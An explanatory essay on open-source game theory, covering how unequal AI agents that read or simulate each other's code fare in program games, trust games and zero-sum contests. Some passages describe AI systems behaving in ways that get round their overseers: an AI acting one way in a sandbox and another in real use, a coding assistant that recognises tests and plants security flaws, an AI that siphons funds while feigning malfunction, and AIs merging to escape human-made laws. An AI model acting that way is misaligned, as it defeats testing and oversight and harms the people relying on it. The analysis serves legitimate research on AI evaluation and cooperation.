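# Unequal ability between AI agents that inspect each other's code

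## What two unequal agents can learn from each other's code

Open-source game theory studies how programs interact when they can read each other's source code before they act. It has become more practical as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision, have begun to deal with one another. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes one trial from December 2025 in which about seventy people let agents built on Anthropic's Claude models bargain for them for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

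When two agents inspect each other's code, one may be able to work out everything the other will do, while the other learns little. The stronger agent is the one with more ability to predict, analyse or prove things about the other from its code. The other is the weaker agent, and the difference in this ability is the capability gap. Strength here does not mean wealth or bargaining position, so the weaker agent may still own the goods that everybody wants.

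### Why agents would show their code

Agents ordinarily read each other's code because promises are easy to make and break. When a seller's agent writes "I will ship once you pay", the buyer's agent has only the seller's word. If it can also read the program that will decide whether the seller ships, it has something to check. Humans make commitments credible with contracts, treaties and audits, which *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) counts as costlier ways of doing so.

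*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the check can fail if the owner changes the code after the inspection or if the other side cannot inspect all of it. A capability gap makes the second failure more likely, because even if one agent discloses every line, the other may understand only a few.

The most far-reaching proposal is for the two AIs to merge instead of relying on promises. Dai (2008), in a mailing-list post titled *trade or merge?*, begins by comparing two options for a pair of corporations. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, roughly the cost of getting the people inside a firm to serve the firm's ends. Dai suggests that two AIs could do better by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their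 utility functions (numerical scores of how much each AI values each outcome), then giving it all their information and assets. Each has to verify only the new AI as it is being built, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans should not count on those laws for protection. Dai also argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with an AI that does not, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

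*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum post, questions whether AIs could coordinate by reading each other's source code. It argues that AIs look less and less likely to have explicit utility functions that anyone could average, and compares reading source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Dai replies there that AIs could still negotiate and jointly build successors with compromise values. That may be true, but somebody has to check the successor. If only the stronger agent can, the weaker one has to hand over everything it has without being able to read the successor's design.

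### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the field's standard model, the program game, in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program can read the other's text before it outputs an action. "Program" can be taken broadly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes model weights, company bylaws and constitutions, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds the prompts that people write for language models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that language models can play these games themselves.

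The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Tennenholtz's version two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use (cooperate) or keep it closed (defect). Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), sets the stakes so that a player who defects gains 1 and costs the other player 2. These payoffs fit, with A's first:

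| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other player does. Here defecting is the best response to both actions, since it yields 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. The only one in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

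CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

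Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. CliqueBot uses its opponent only as a file, so it doesn't need to understand what the code does. This makes it fragile. Critch points out that a single irrelevant comment in one copy is enough to make the other copy defect.

Tennenholtz's second theorem bears more directly on unequal agents. A player's guaranteed payoff is the most it can secure whatever the other does. In the table that is 1, which each player can secure by defecting. For two players, the theorem extends the copy-matching trick to any outcome they can reach with their available actions, chosen at random if they like, as long as each gets at least its guaranteed payoff. The even split of 2 and 2 is therefore only one equilibrium among many, and others are unfair to one player. For example,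 if A always cooperates and B cooperates six times in ten, A averages 1.2 and B averages 2.4. A pair of programs can sustain this split because a player that deviates from it gets at most 1.

### Comparing, running, proving

Checking whether two files are identical takes so little skill that a weak agent does it as reliably as a strong one. But two agents of unequal ability have different code, so comparing all of it will always show a difference. The comparison helps only if both agents let the same short program make the decision, and that program is simple enough for the weaker agent to understand before agreeing to use it.

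An agent can simulate another by running its code to see what it does. Cooper and colleagues favour simulation because it works on programs that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks. But two agents that simulate each other can get stuck in a loop, where A runs B, which runs A, which runs B. The simplest fix, which they take from earlier work by Oesterheld, is a program that cooperates with some small probability without running its opponent, and otherwise runs its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent did. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations stops after 20 steps on average.

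The capability gap affects how much compute an agent needs to predict the other by simulating it. A weaker agent may have to run a program much larger than itself, many times over. In a trust game where one agent can simulate the other, the outcome depends on how many resources the simulation takes. Simulation can also be unsafe. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* notes that AIs will find it hard to sandbox other AIs (run them without letting them affect anything outside) for the same reasons that humans do. The risk presumably grows with the capability of the sandboxed program.

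The most ambitious way to use another agent's code is to prove what that agent will do, which lets the reader rely on the prediction without having run anything. This is also where a gap in ability can do the most damage. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The opponent's code is a single instruction to defect. If the program can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it finds none, cooperates, and gets the worst payoff in the game. Given the same opponent code and a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. The length limit is the program's proof budget, and programs with unequal budgets can produce stranger results than this one. For large neural networks the budget may hardly matter, since Cooper and colleagues think it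 may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about their outputs.

### The same string, two readers

Benthall and Chuang, in *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (2012), study a very simple version of the problem. Two players each write a program that takes the same random string of 0s and 1s and guesses how many 1s it contains. If only one program guesses correctly, its player takes the prize. If both do, the players split it, and if neither does, neither player gets anything.

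The rules differ for the two players only in how long their programs may run. The first player's program must run in constant time, meaning that it may not take longer on longer strings. The second player's program may take time proportional to the string's length. Counting requires that much time, so the second player counts and is always right, while the first has to guess.

If the guess is right with probability *q*, the first player expects *q*/2 of the prize and the second expects 1 − *q*/2. For ten coin tosses, the best blind guess is five heads, which is right for 252 of the 1,024 possible strings, so the first player expects about 12 per cent of the prize and the second about 88 per cent. If both could count the heads, each would expect half.

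The weaker player had the whole string but could not work out the answer from it. An agent that receives code it cannot analyse is in the same position. Benthall and Chuang then describe a second game in which both players can read everything but only one can reliably work out good play. They prove that the stronger player does better than the weaker one on average, but they cannot say by how much, and they concede that the limits they put on the players are contrived.

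A more serious limitation here is that both games are contests over a prize or a fixed total, so the better reader's advantage must come at the other's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent may badly want the other to read it correctly.

### What the code gives away

Most directly, an agent that reads another's code can learn which action the other will take and choose the best response to it. Whether this hurts the other agent depends on the game.

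Code can also contain private facts. Erdogan and colleagues describe a buyer's agent whose user hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that finds this figure knows how far it can push the price. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of bargaining agents, once an agent discloses the worst price it would accept, the simulated opponent offers exactly that price and refuses to improve it.

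Language models do not always benefit from knowing more than the other side in a negotiation. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of identical models haggle over groceries, sometimes telling only one side the other's price limit. Theory predicts that the informed side takes most of the surplus, the gap between the two limits, but with all five models the uninformed side took most of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, took 70 per cent of the surplus as the buyer when only the seller knew the other side's limit. The uninformed agents made bold opening offers because they did not know the other side's limit, while the informed agents opened with modest offers and then made concessions.

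It would be unwise to rely on that. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit, it became a stronger bargainer but a less honest one. Newer models also differ a good deal from one another. Erdogan and colleagues scored bargains from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. They told both sides either only whether a profitable price existed or exactly what both limits were. The exact figures raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83 and cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. The harm from a leaked limit seems to depend heavily on which model reads it.

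Inspecting code can also reveal flaws. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe "policy exploitation", in which one agent identifies a flaw in another and builds its strategy around it. They expect this most where capabilities are unequal, because the stronger agent is better placed to spot the flaw and act on it. An agent that shares its full code also discloses flaws it usually doesn't know about, so it can't weigh the harm of revealing them as it could with something it does know, such as its own lowest price.

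### Gaining from a reader

Against all this stands the fact that an agent can profit from a reader. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the row player a higher payoff than Down whatever the column player does. The column player can see that, so it plays Left, and both get 1. If the row player instead visibly commits to Down in advance, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 2.

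Commitment means fixing an action or a rule in advance so that the other player can see it and rely on it. The leader is the player who chooses first and whose choice the other can see. Merely announcing Down would not work, because the column player knows that the row player could go back to Up and collect 3. The row player can guarantee itself only 1, by playing Up. To get 2, it needs the column player to understand its code. If the column player cannot make sense of the disclosed code, it has no reason to switch from Left, so a strong leader can lose out because the other agent is too weak to read it.

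The row player can also be worse off when the column player is better at predicting what its code will do. Suppose the row player raises its average further by committing to a weighted coin toss that selects Down 51 per cent of the time. Right remains the column player's best response, and the row player averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This depends on the column player knowing the odds but being unable to predict the result of the toss. If it could predict the result, it would answer every Up with Left, and the row player's average would fall to 1.51.

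So the same disclosure can help or badly hurt the agent that makes it, depending on the game and on how much the reader can see. Who gains when the stronger agent reads the weaker one's code is a separate question from who gains when the weaker agent reads the stronger one's.

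## A trust game in which one agent can simulate the other

In many deals one side has to hand something over before it knows how the other will behave. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, work through an example. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to defect, in which case it pretends to malfunction and siphons off both her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

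| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bobble defects one time in five, Alice breaks even by trusting it (0.8 × $25,000 = 0.2 × $100,000), so she should trust it if it defects less often. But as long as there is any chance that she will trust it, Bobble earns more by defecting ($150,000 instead of $25,000), so it always defects. Alice expects this and walks out. Both end up with nothing, although cooperating would have given each of them $25,000.

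### Paying to look

Bobble now shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out whether it will cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulation shows exactly what the AI will do, and that the AI either does not know that it is in a simulation or cannot react to the fact. Alice then trusts the AI if it cooperated in the sandbox and walks out if it defected. This adds a row to the table:

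| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

It isn't stable for Alice always to simulate and Bobble always to cooperate. If Bobble always cooperates, Alice can save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating, but then Bobble should defect. So in any equilibrium where they do business, both have to randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other with no better option.

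Simulating saves Alice 100 whenever Bobble would have defected. If Bobble defects with probability *d*, simulating saves her 100*d* on average, and she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when 100*d* = 7. Bobble therefore defects 7 per cent of the time.

Bobble gets 25 (in thousands of dollars) from cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting yields 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she simulates with probability *s*, Bobble is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when 150(1 − *s*) = 25, so she simulates five times in six. On average, Alice gains 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble gains 25.

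Both sides gain from the disclosure, including the side that made it. But simulation only makes this better outcome possible and doesn't guarantee it, because the old outcome is still an equilibrium. If Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, Alice would find a cooperative AI too rarely for a simulation to be worth $7,000, so she walks out without running one.

It is a little surprising that any benefit remains when simulation has a cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games from economics, even a small cost of observing the leader's action leaves both players with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. This doesn't happen in the trust game because Bobble cheats just often enough to make checking worthwhile. If Bobble were always honest, nobody would pay to check, and its honesty would earn it nothing.

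Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players in a class of games they call generalised trust games. A game is in this class if letting the player who may be simulated commit to an action in advance would make both players strictly better off than in any Nash equilibrium. The game above qualifies, since a binding promise by Bobble to cooperate would raise both payoffs from 0 to 25. In every generalised trust game, if simulating lowers the reader's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium in which the reader sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than they could without simulation. The theorem also requires that whenever the reader has more than one best response, they all give the other player the same payoff.

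Outside this class, simulation can help or hurt. In zero-sum games, for example, only the reader can benefit. Deciding whether simulation can make both players better off in an arbitrary game is co-NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method does it quickly for all large games.

### What a weaker reader pays

The $7,000 cost can represent Alice's ability, since a weaker agent has to spend more to learn the same thing. Kovařík and colleagues don't interpret the cost this way, but a short calculation from their payoffs shows what this interpretation would imply.

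Suppose simulation costs Alice *c* thousand dollars and Bobble defects with probability *d*. Alice is indifferent between simulating Bobble and trusting Bobble without simulating when 100*d* = *c*, so Bobble defects *c* per cent of the time. Her average gain, in thousands of dollars, is 25(1 − *c*/100) − *c* = 25 − 1.25*c*. This falls to zero at *c* = 20, so an agent with a higher simulation cost gains nothing from seeing the code.

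| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice gains | Bobble gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| above $20,000 | 20% or more | never | 0 | 0 |

Alice's rate of simulation depends only on what would tempt Bobble. Bobble's payoffs don't change with her costs, so she would not simulate more often if she were better at reading code. Her costs do affect how honest Bobble has to be. At a cost of $7,000, Alice gets $8,750 less than she would from a partner she could trust completely. Two-thirds of that goes to the programmer. She loses the rest to defections, which would be less common if simulation cost her less.

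As long as simulating costs Alice less than the threshold, Bobble gets $25,000 however well she reads code, so only Alice loses by being a weaker reader. Above the threshold, Bobble loses the $25,000 too, so a stronger agent that wants the deal has a reason to make its code easy to run or to pay for the inspection. Suppose that simulating costs Alice $30,000 and Bobble refunds slightly more than $10,000 each time she does it. Her own cost falls to just under $20,000, which makes the deal barely worthwhile for her. Bobble pays the refund five times in six and still keeps about $16,700 on average.

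Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that a reader who receives a refund will be tempted to do a less thorough analysis and keep part of the money.

### An AI that recognises the simulation

All of this depends on the AI behaving in the sandbox as it would with real money. A stronger agent may be able to tell the difference, particularly if a weaker one built the sandbox. If Bobble's AI always recognises the simulation, it can cooperate there and defect afterwards. Alice then pays $7,000 for a false result and loses her savings as well.

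The AI doesn't need to recognise simulations reliably to gain from defecting. Suppose that Bobble plans to defect, but recognises a simulation with probability *r* and cooperates whenever it does. Even if Alice simulates every time, defecting earns Bobble 150*r* on average, against 25 for cooperating, so defecting is better once *r* exceeds one in six. Alice can then no longer deter Bobble by simulating once before each deal, and she goes back to walking out.

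*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem for companies that test their own models. In its example, a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would insert a security flaw in 1 per cent of its tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests without a flaw, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But this calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. An assistant that recognised every test would pass them all whether or not it was misaligned, so the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

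They cite an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worked out midway through a biology test that it was probably being tested. Running more tests does not help much if a model can recognize all of them from the same clue.

### A reader that learns only the odds

The simulation in Alice's game also had to reveal exactly what the AI would do, including the result of any random choice. This is a strong assumption, because a program can use randomness that nobody can predict from its code. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues study a reader who learns only the probabilities. In their rock-paper-scissors example, a robot picks each move with probability one third. A reader who can predict its move wins every time, but knowing only the probabilities gives no advantage.

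Their trust game has slightly different payoffs. Bob, who acts through a robot, asks Alice to lend him $100,000. If she does and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If the robot defects, Bob keeps her money. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice could predict the exact action, the earlier reasoning would apply. Bob would send a defecting robot 2 per cent of the time, and on average Alice would gain $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

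Now suppose Alice learns only the odds that Bob's robot will cooperate. Bob could replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Alice would see the 1 per cent risk in the code, but she would accept it because trusting would still earn her $18,800 on average. Bob can lower the odds further by the same reasoning. At 85 per cent, trusting earns Alice an average of $2,000, which just recovers what she spent on the simulation. Bob can go lower still, because she has already spent that money by the time she knows the odds. At that point, trusting is better for her than walking out as long as the robot cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83 per cent.

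At that rate Alice's expected gain from trusting is zero, and paying for the simulation leaves her $2,000 down. She therefore has no reason to simulate. This returns her to the original game, where she can only trust blindly or walk out, so she walks out.

In this game, a reader who learns only the odds gains nothing from the simulation, however little it costs. A weaker reader in Bobble's game also got a smaller share, but could increase it by finding a cheaper way to run the code.

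Bob loses too, because his ability to adjust his robot's odds slightly leaves him with nothing instead of $20,000. He would do better if he could show that his robot contains no unpredictable source of randomness. Its odds would then always be 0 or 100 per cent, so anyone who knew them would know its action. A weaker reader may find it much easier to check that a program has no access to a random number generator than to work out everything else it does.

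Alice's trouble also comes from her freedom to choose after simulating. Both models assume she does whatever is best for her at that point, so she cannot turn down a robot that cooperates 84 per cent of the time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* describes a different arrangement.

In the simulation problems of *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a tester may run an agent several times in a row and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. If an agent misbehaves with a fixed probability in each run, its chance of being deployed falls exponentially with the number of runs. The prospect of being tested also gives even a misaligned agent a reason to behave well most or all of the time.

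Suppose Alice commits to such a rule by promising to run the robot four times and lend only if it cooperates every time. A robot that cooperates with probability *p* then earns Bob *p*⁴(100 − 80*p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 1, so Bob does best with a robot that always cooperates. With three runs, he would do slightly better with one that cooperates about 94 per cent of the time. An agent that sees only four samples but commits to a strict rule can therefore do better than one that knows the exact odds and decides afterwards. This works only if Bob believes Alice will follow the rule, and he has reason to doubt it, because once his robot always cooperates, she would save money by skipping the tests.

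### Partial trust

A reader who can't bind herself may still benefit from knowing the odds if she has a safer way to do business. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues give Alice one. She can secretly register her business in a jurisdiction with higher taxes and more secure banks, which halves the profits but makes it much harder for the robot to steal from her. The loan on the old terms is now full trust, and the new option, partial trust, adds a row to the table:

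| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |

Bob can again start from a robot that always cooperates and lower its probability of cooperating, *p*, but he now has to stop earlier. Alice is indifferent between full and partial trust when 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 75/85, or about 88 per cent. If Bob goes any lower, she switches to partial trust, and his average payoff drops from about $29,400 to about $11,800. At 88 per cent Alice still expects to make about $5,900, which can go towards the cost of the simulation.

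In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits the 88 per cent robot and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise gives partial trust. With a simulation cost of $2,000, the paper's formulas imply that Bob submits the defecting robot 8 per cent of the time and Alice simulates 31 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. If Alice could predict the robot's exact action at the same cost, she would gain $17,600 and Bob $20,000, so she bears most of the loss from her weaker prediction. The highest simulation cost at which she still gains is also lower than with exact prediction, at about $4,800.

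Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show that partial trust must offer a better ratio of gain to potential loss than full trust does. Here the ratios are 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Lending half the money would not help, because it would halve both the profit and the possible loss, and Alice could get the same averages by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out. Bob must also value full trust enough that he would rather keep it than cheat more under partial trust.

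### When the stronger agent sees the weaker agent's move

Partial trust works only because the robot cannot tell whether Alice has trusted it partially or fully. If it could, Bob would submit a robot that always defects against partial trust and cooperates 83 per cent of the time against full trust. Partial trust would then cost Alice $25,000 and full trust would earn her nothing on average, so being able to read the robot's code would not help her.

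Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite two-player game where the reader moves first and the other player sees the move before responding. If the reader can learn only the odds, being able to simulate never creates an equilibrium better for both players than those they already had. The theorem assumes that the responding player never chooses a response when another would be strictly better for both.

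The proof generalises Bob's trick. The responding player picks one of the reader's possible moves and responds to it so that the reader gets only its guaranteed payoff. It responds to every other move in the way that hurts the reader most. The reader's best option is then the move that the responder picked, but this earns the reader no more than it could have got without simulating. Since simulating carries a payoff penalty, the reader doesn't simulate, and any cooperation that depended on simulation fails.

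The theorem is about a player who sees the reader's move, but a player who can reliably predict that move from the reader's code is in the same position. So when a weaker agent exchanges code with a stronger one, the weaker agent could correctly read every probability in the stronger agent's program and still get only its guaranteed payoff, because the stronger agent already knows how it will react. Showing its own code cancels the benefit of reading the stronger agent's code, so the weaker agent would be better off if only the stronger agent showed its code.

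A weaker agent still has options, because the theorem does not cover a reader who learns the exact action. In Bobble's game, Alice gains $16,250 whether or not the AI sees her decision to trust before it acts. A weaker agent could therefore insist on a program without unpredictable randomness. It could also keep its choice between full and partial trust out of the code it discloses, or make that choice with a random draw that the stronger agent cannot predict, as long as the stronger agent doesn't see the result before it acts.

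## Games in which being read costs the weaker agent

In both trust games, the player at risk of being cheated read the other player's code, which helped her decide whether to do business. But the reader may instead be the stronger agent, and may learn from the weaker agent's code how to win or steal.

### Guessing a number

Kovařík and colleagues give a simple example in which two players each pick a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the second player pays 1 to the first. Otherwise, the first pays 1 to the second. The first player can also pay to simulate the second and learn the number it will pick.

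Suppose *N* is 3. Without simulation, both players do best to pick at random, so their numbers match one time in three. The reader loses 1/3 on average and the other player gains 1/3. If the reader simulates, it matches every time, and the other player loses 1 whichever number it picks. Simulating raises the reader's average payoff by 4/3, before subtracting the cost of simulating, so it will simulate whenever that cost is below 4/3.

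| *N* | Other player's average without simulation | With simulation | Most the reader would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.80 | −1 | 1.80 |

The reader may gain very little from this. If *N* is 3 and simulating costs 1.20, the reader's average payoff rises from −0.33 to −0.20, while the other player's falls from 0.33 to −1. The other player loses 1.33, but the reader gains only 0.13 after subtracting the 1.20 cost of the simulation.

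Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation never helps the simulated player in a zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses, apart from the cost of simulating. This holds whatever that cost is. When the reader doesn't simulate, it plays its best response to the other player's overall strategy, which already holds that player to its usual payoff or less. When the reader does simulate, it can choose the most damaging reply to each action, which is at least as bad for the other player.

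Disclosure does no harm in some games, such as noughts and crosses, where a player with a perfect plan can always draw, even against an opponent who knows the plan. The guessing game has no such plan. With three numbers, a player can guarantee itself an average of 1/3 if its pick stays secret, but only −1 if the reader can predict it. So an agent in a zero-sum contest gains nothing by disclosing its code, and it does worse if its best play depends on being unpredictable. A weaker agent may lose even at noughts and crosses, because its plan is more likely to contain mistakes that a reader can find.

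### A joint project with a password

Secrecy can also matter when both sides stand to gain. In the joint-project game, another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice again reads the other agent, but this time she is the stronger one. She proposes a startup to Bob. If he declines, neither gets anything. If he accepts, the startup succeeds, and he puts the profit in a savings account with a four-letter password. Alice can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password.

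| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob declines | 0 | 0 |
| Bob accepts, Alice leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| Bob accepts, Alice guesses correctly | 200 | −10 |
| Bob accepts, Alice guesses wrongly | −999 | 123 |

Bob's −10 represents the opportunities he gave up for the project. A wrong guess sends Alice to jail, and Bob's extra 23 apparently represents schadenfreude, since the paper cites a study of it.

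There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a blind guess almost always ends in jail. If Alice's guess is right with probability *q*, guessing beats leaving the account alone only when 200*q* − 999(1 − *q*) > 100, or when *q* is above about 92 per cent. A blind guess is far less likely than that to be right, so Alice does better to leave the account alone. Bob can therefore safely accept, and both earn 100.

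Now suppose Alice can simulate Bob and learn his password at a cost of 5. Once the startup has succeeded, she gets 100 if she leaves the account alone and 195 if she simulates Bob and steals the money, so she steals it. Bob can work this out in advance. He would end up with −10 if he accepted and 0 if he declined, so he declines. Alice then gets nothing, whereas she would have got 100 if she had been unable to simulate him.

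Alice can't solve this by promising not to look, because stealing would still earn her an extra 95 after Bob accepts. Bob needs to know that she cannot read his code, or that reading it would reduce her payoff by more than 100. Alice should therefore want a limit on her own access, and would give up almost 100 for one that Bob believes in.

The timing matters a little. If Alice has to pay for the simulation before she knows whether Bob will accept, he can accept 5 per cent of the time, which makes simulating barely worth its cost. But she then simulates often enough that he gains nothing on average.

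Bobble's disclosure helped because Bobble was the one who could steal, and the reader could check that it wouldn't. Here Alice, the reader, is the one who could steal, so Bob should refuse to disclose. The outcome also depends on how much better Alice is at prediction. If she could predict the password only 80 per cent of the time, guessing would lose her about 40 on average, so she would leave the account alone and the project would go ahead. If the penalty for a wrong guess were smaller, a smaller capability gap would be enough to ruin the deal.

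### A moderate price for reading

A complete ban on reading isn't always best. Kovařík and colleagues combine the two games into one where both players do best when simulation has a moderate cost. Either player can walk out, which leaves both with nothing. If both stay, Bob chooses between the joint project and a guessing game with stakes of 150. The guessing game has so many numbers that Alice almost always loses unless she simulates.

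If Alice cannot simulate Bob, she walks out because he prefers the guessing game, which earns him 150 instead of 100. If simulation is free, Bob walks out because Alice would beat him at the guessing game and rob him in the joint project.

If simulating reduces Alice's payoff by 101, it isn't worthwhile just to steal the password, because the theft gains her only 100. Simulating is still worthwhile as a defence against the guessing game, where it turns a loss of 150 into a win of 150. Alice has to decide whether to simulate before she knows which game Bob has picked. If she never simulated, he would always pick the guessing game.

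In equilibrium, Bob picks the guessing game one time in 200 and Alice simulates about 26 per cent of the time. When she simulates, she nearly always finds a password, and she steals the money because she has already paid for the simulation. Even so, Alice averages about 99 and Bob about 71. These figures follow from the payoffs above, but Kovařík and colleagues give 75 for Bob because they treat his payoff after a theft as roughly zero. They also say he picks the guessing game one time in 400, which seems to be a mistake.

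The same calculation shows that Alice and Bob can both profit when simulation costs between 100 and 180. Below 100, stealing brings in more than the simulation costs, and Bob can't expect a profit. Above 180, simulation is too expensive to protect Alice, so she walks out.

This supports charging for access to code in some cases where a ban would prevent the deal. The right price depends on how much the reader could steal and how badly it needs to protect itself. A capability gap also affects which limits work. Scrambling the code might add 150 to a weak reader's costs but only 10 to a strong reader's, so it would mostly keep out the wrong agent. A fee for each simulation would add the same amount to both readers' costs.

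Bob would also benefit from a harsher penalty for cheating. If he lost 300 when Alice caught him in the guessing game, she would need to simulate only about 15 per cent of the time, and his average would rise to about 84.

### Revealing the odds but not the draw

The joint project fails because Alice learns the exact password. Learning only that Bob picks each of the 456,976 passwords with equal probability would not help her. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues use this idea to prove that in some games simulation can make both players better off if it reveals only the probability of each action, but not if it reveals the exact action.

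The example adds a password to the partial-trust game, where Alice can lend to Bob's robot on risky terms, on safer terms or not at all. Either player can also refuse to take part, in which case each loses $200,000. If they play, Bob ends up with more than he would have had after a refusal, and he puts the difference in an account with one of three passwords. If Alice guesses the password, she wins the whole amount plus $1,000 for "feeling smug". If she guesses wrong, she loses twice what a correct guess would have won, so guessing at random loses her money on average.

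Suppose simulation costs less than $100 and reveals the exact password. Whenever Bob is likely enough to play, Alice simulates and takes the money, which leaves him $1,000 worse off than if he had refused. He therefore refuses at least nine times in ten, and both lose heavily on average.

If simulation reveals only the odds, Alice learns how likely the robot is to cooperate and that all three passwords are equally likely. She leaves the account alone, and the same cooperation occurs as in the partial-trust game. At a simulation cost of $100, the paper's formulas imply average gains of about $5,800 for Alice and $17,200 for Bob. Without simulation, she would not lend and both would get nothing.

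The theorem shows only that such games exist. In the plain trust game, hidden randomness hurt both players, because it let Bob make his robot slightly less honest until Alice had no reason to deal with him. But Bob can use hidden randomness for one choice and not for another. He does best if Alice can't predict his password but can predict exactly whether his robot will cooperate. A weaker agent could therefore disclose a decision program with no source of randomness and generate its passwords elsewhere. This is easier with ordinary software than with a single neural network that does both.

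### Where the randomness comes from

This protection works only if even a much stronger reader cannot predict the draw. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, calculate how much randomness that requires when two players repeat the two-number guessing game. A player that tosses a fresh coin in every round breaks even against any reader.

Suppose instead that the player has only 60 random bits for 100 rounds, and its program computes the remaining moves from those. A reader with unlimited computing power can list all 2⁶⁰ sequences of moves the program might produce. In each round, it bets on the move that comes next in most of the remaining sequences, then crosses out the sequences that turned out wrong. Budinich and Fortnow prove that this reader wins at least 0.4 per round on average, in line with the 40 per cent shortfall in random bits.

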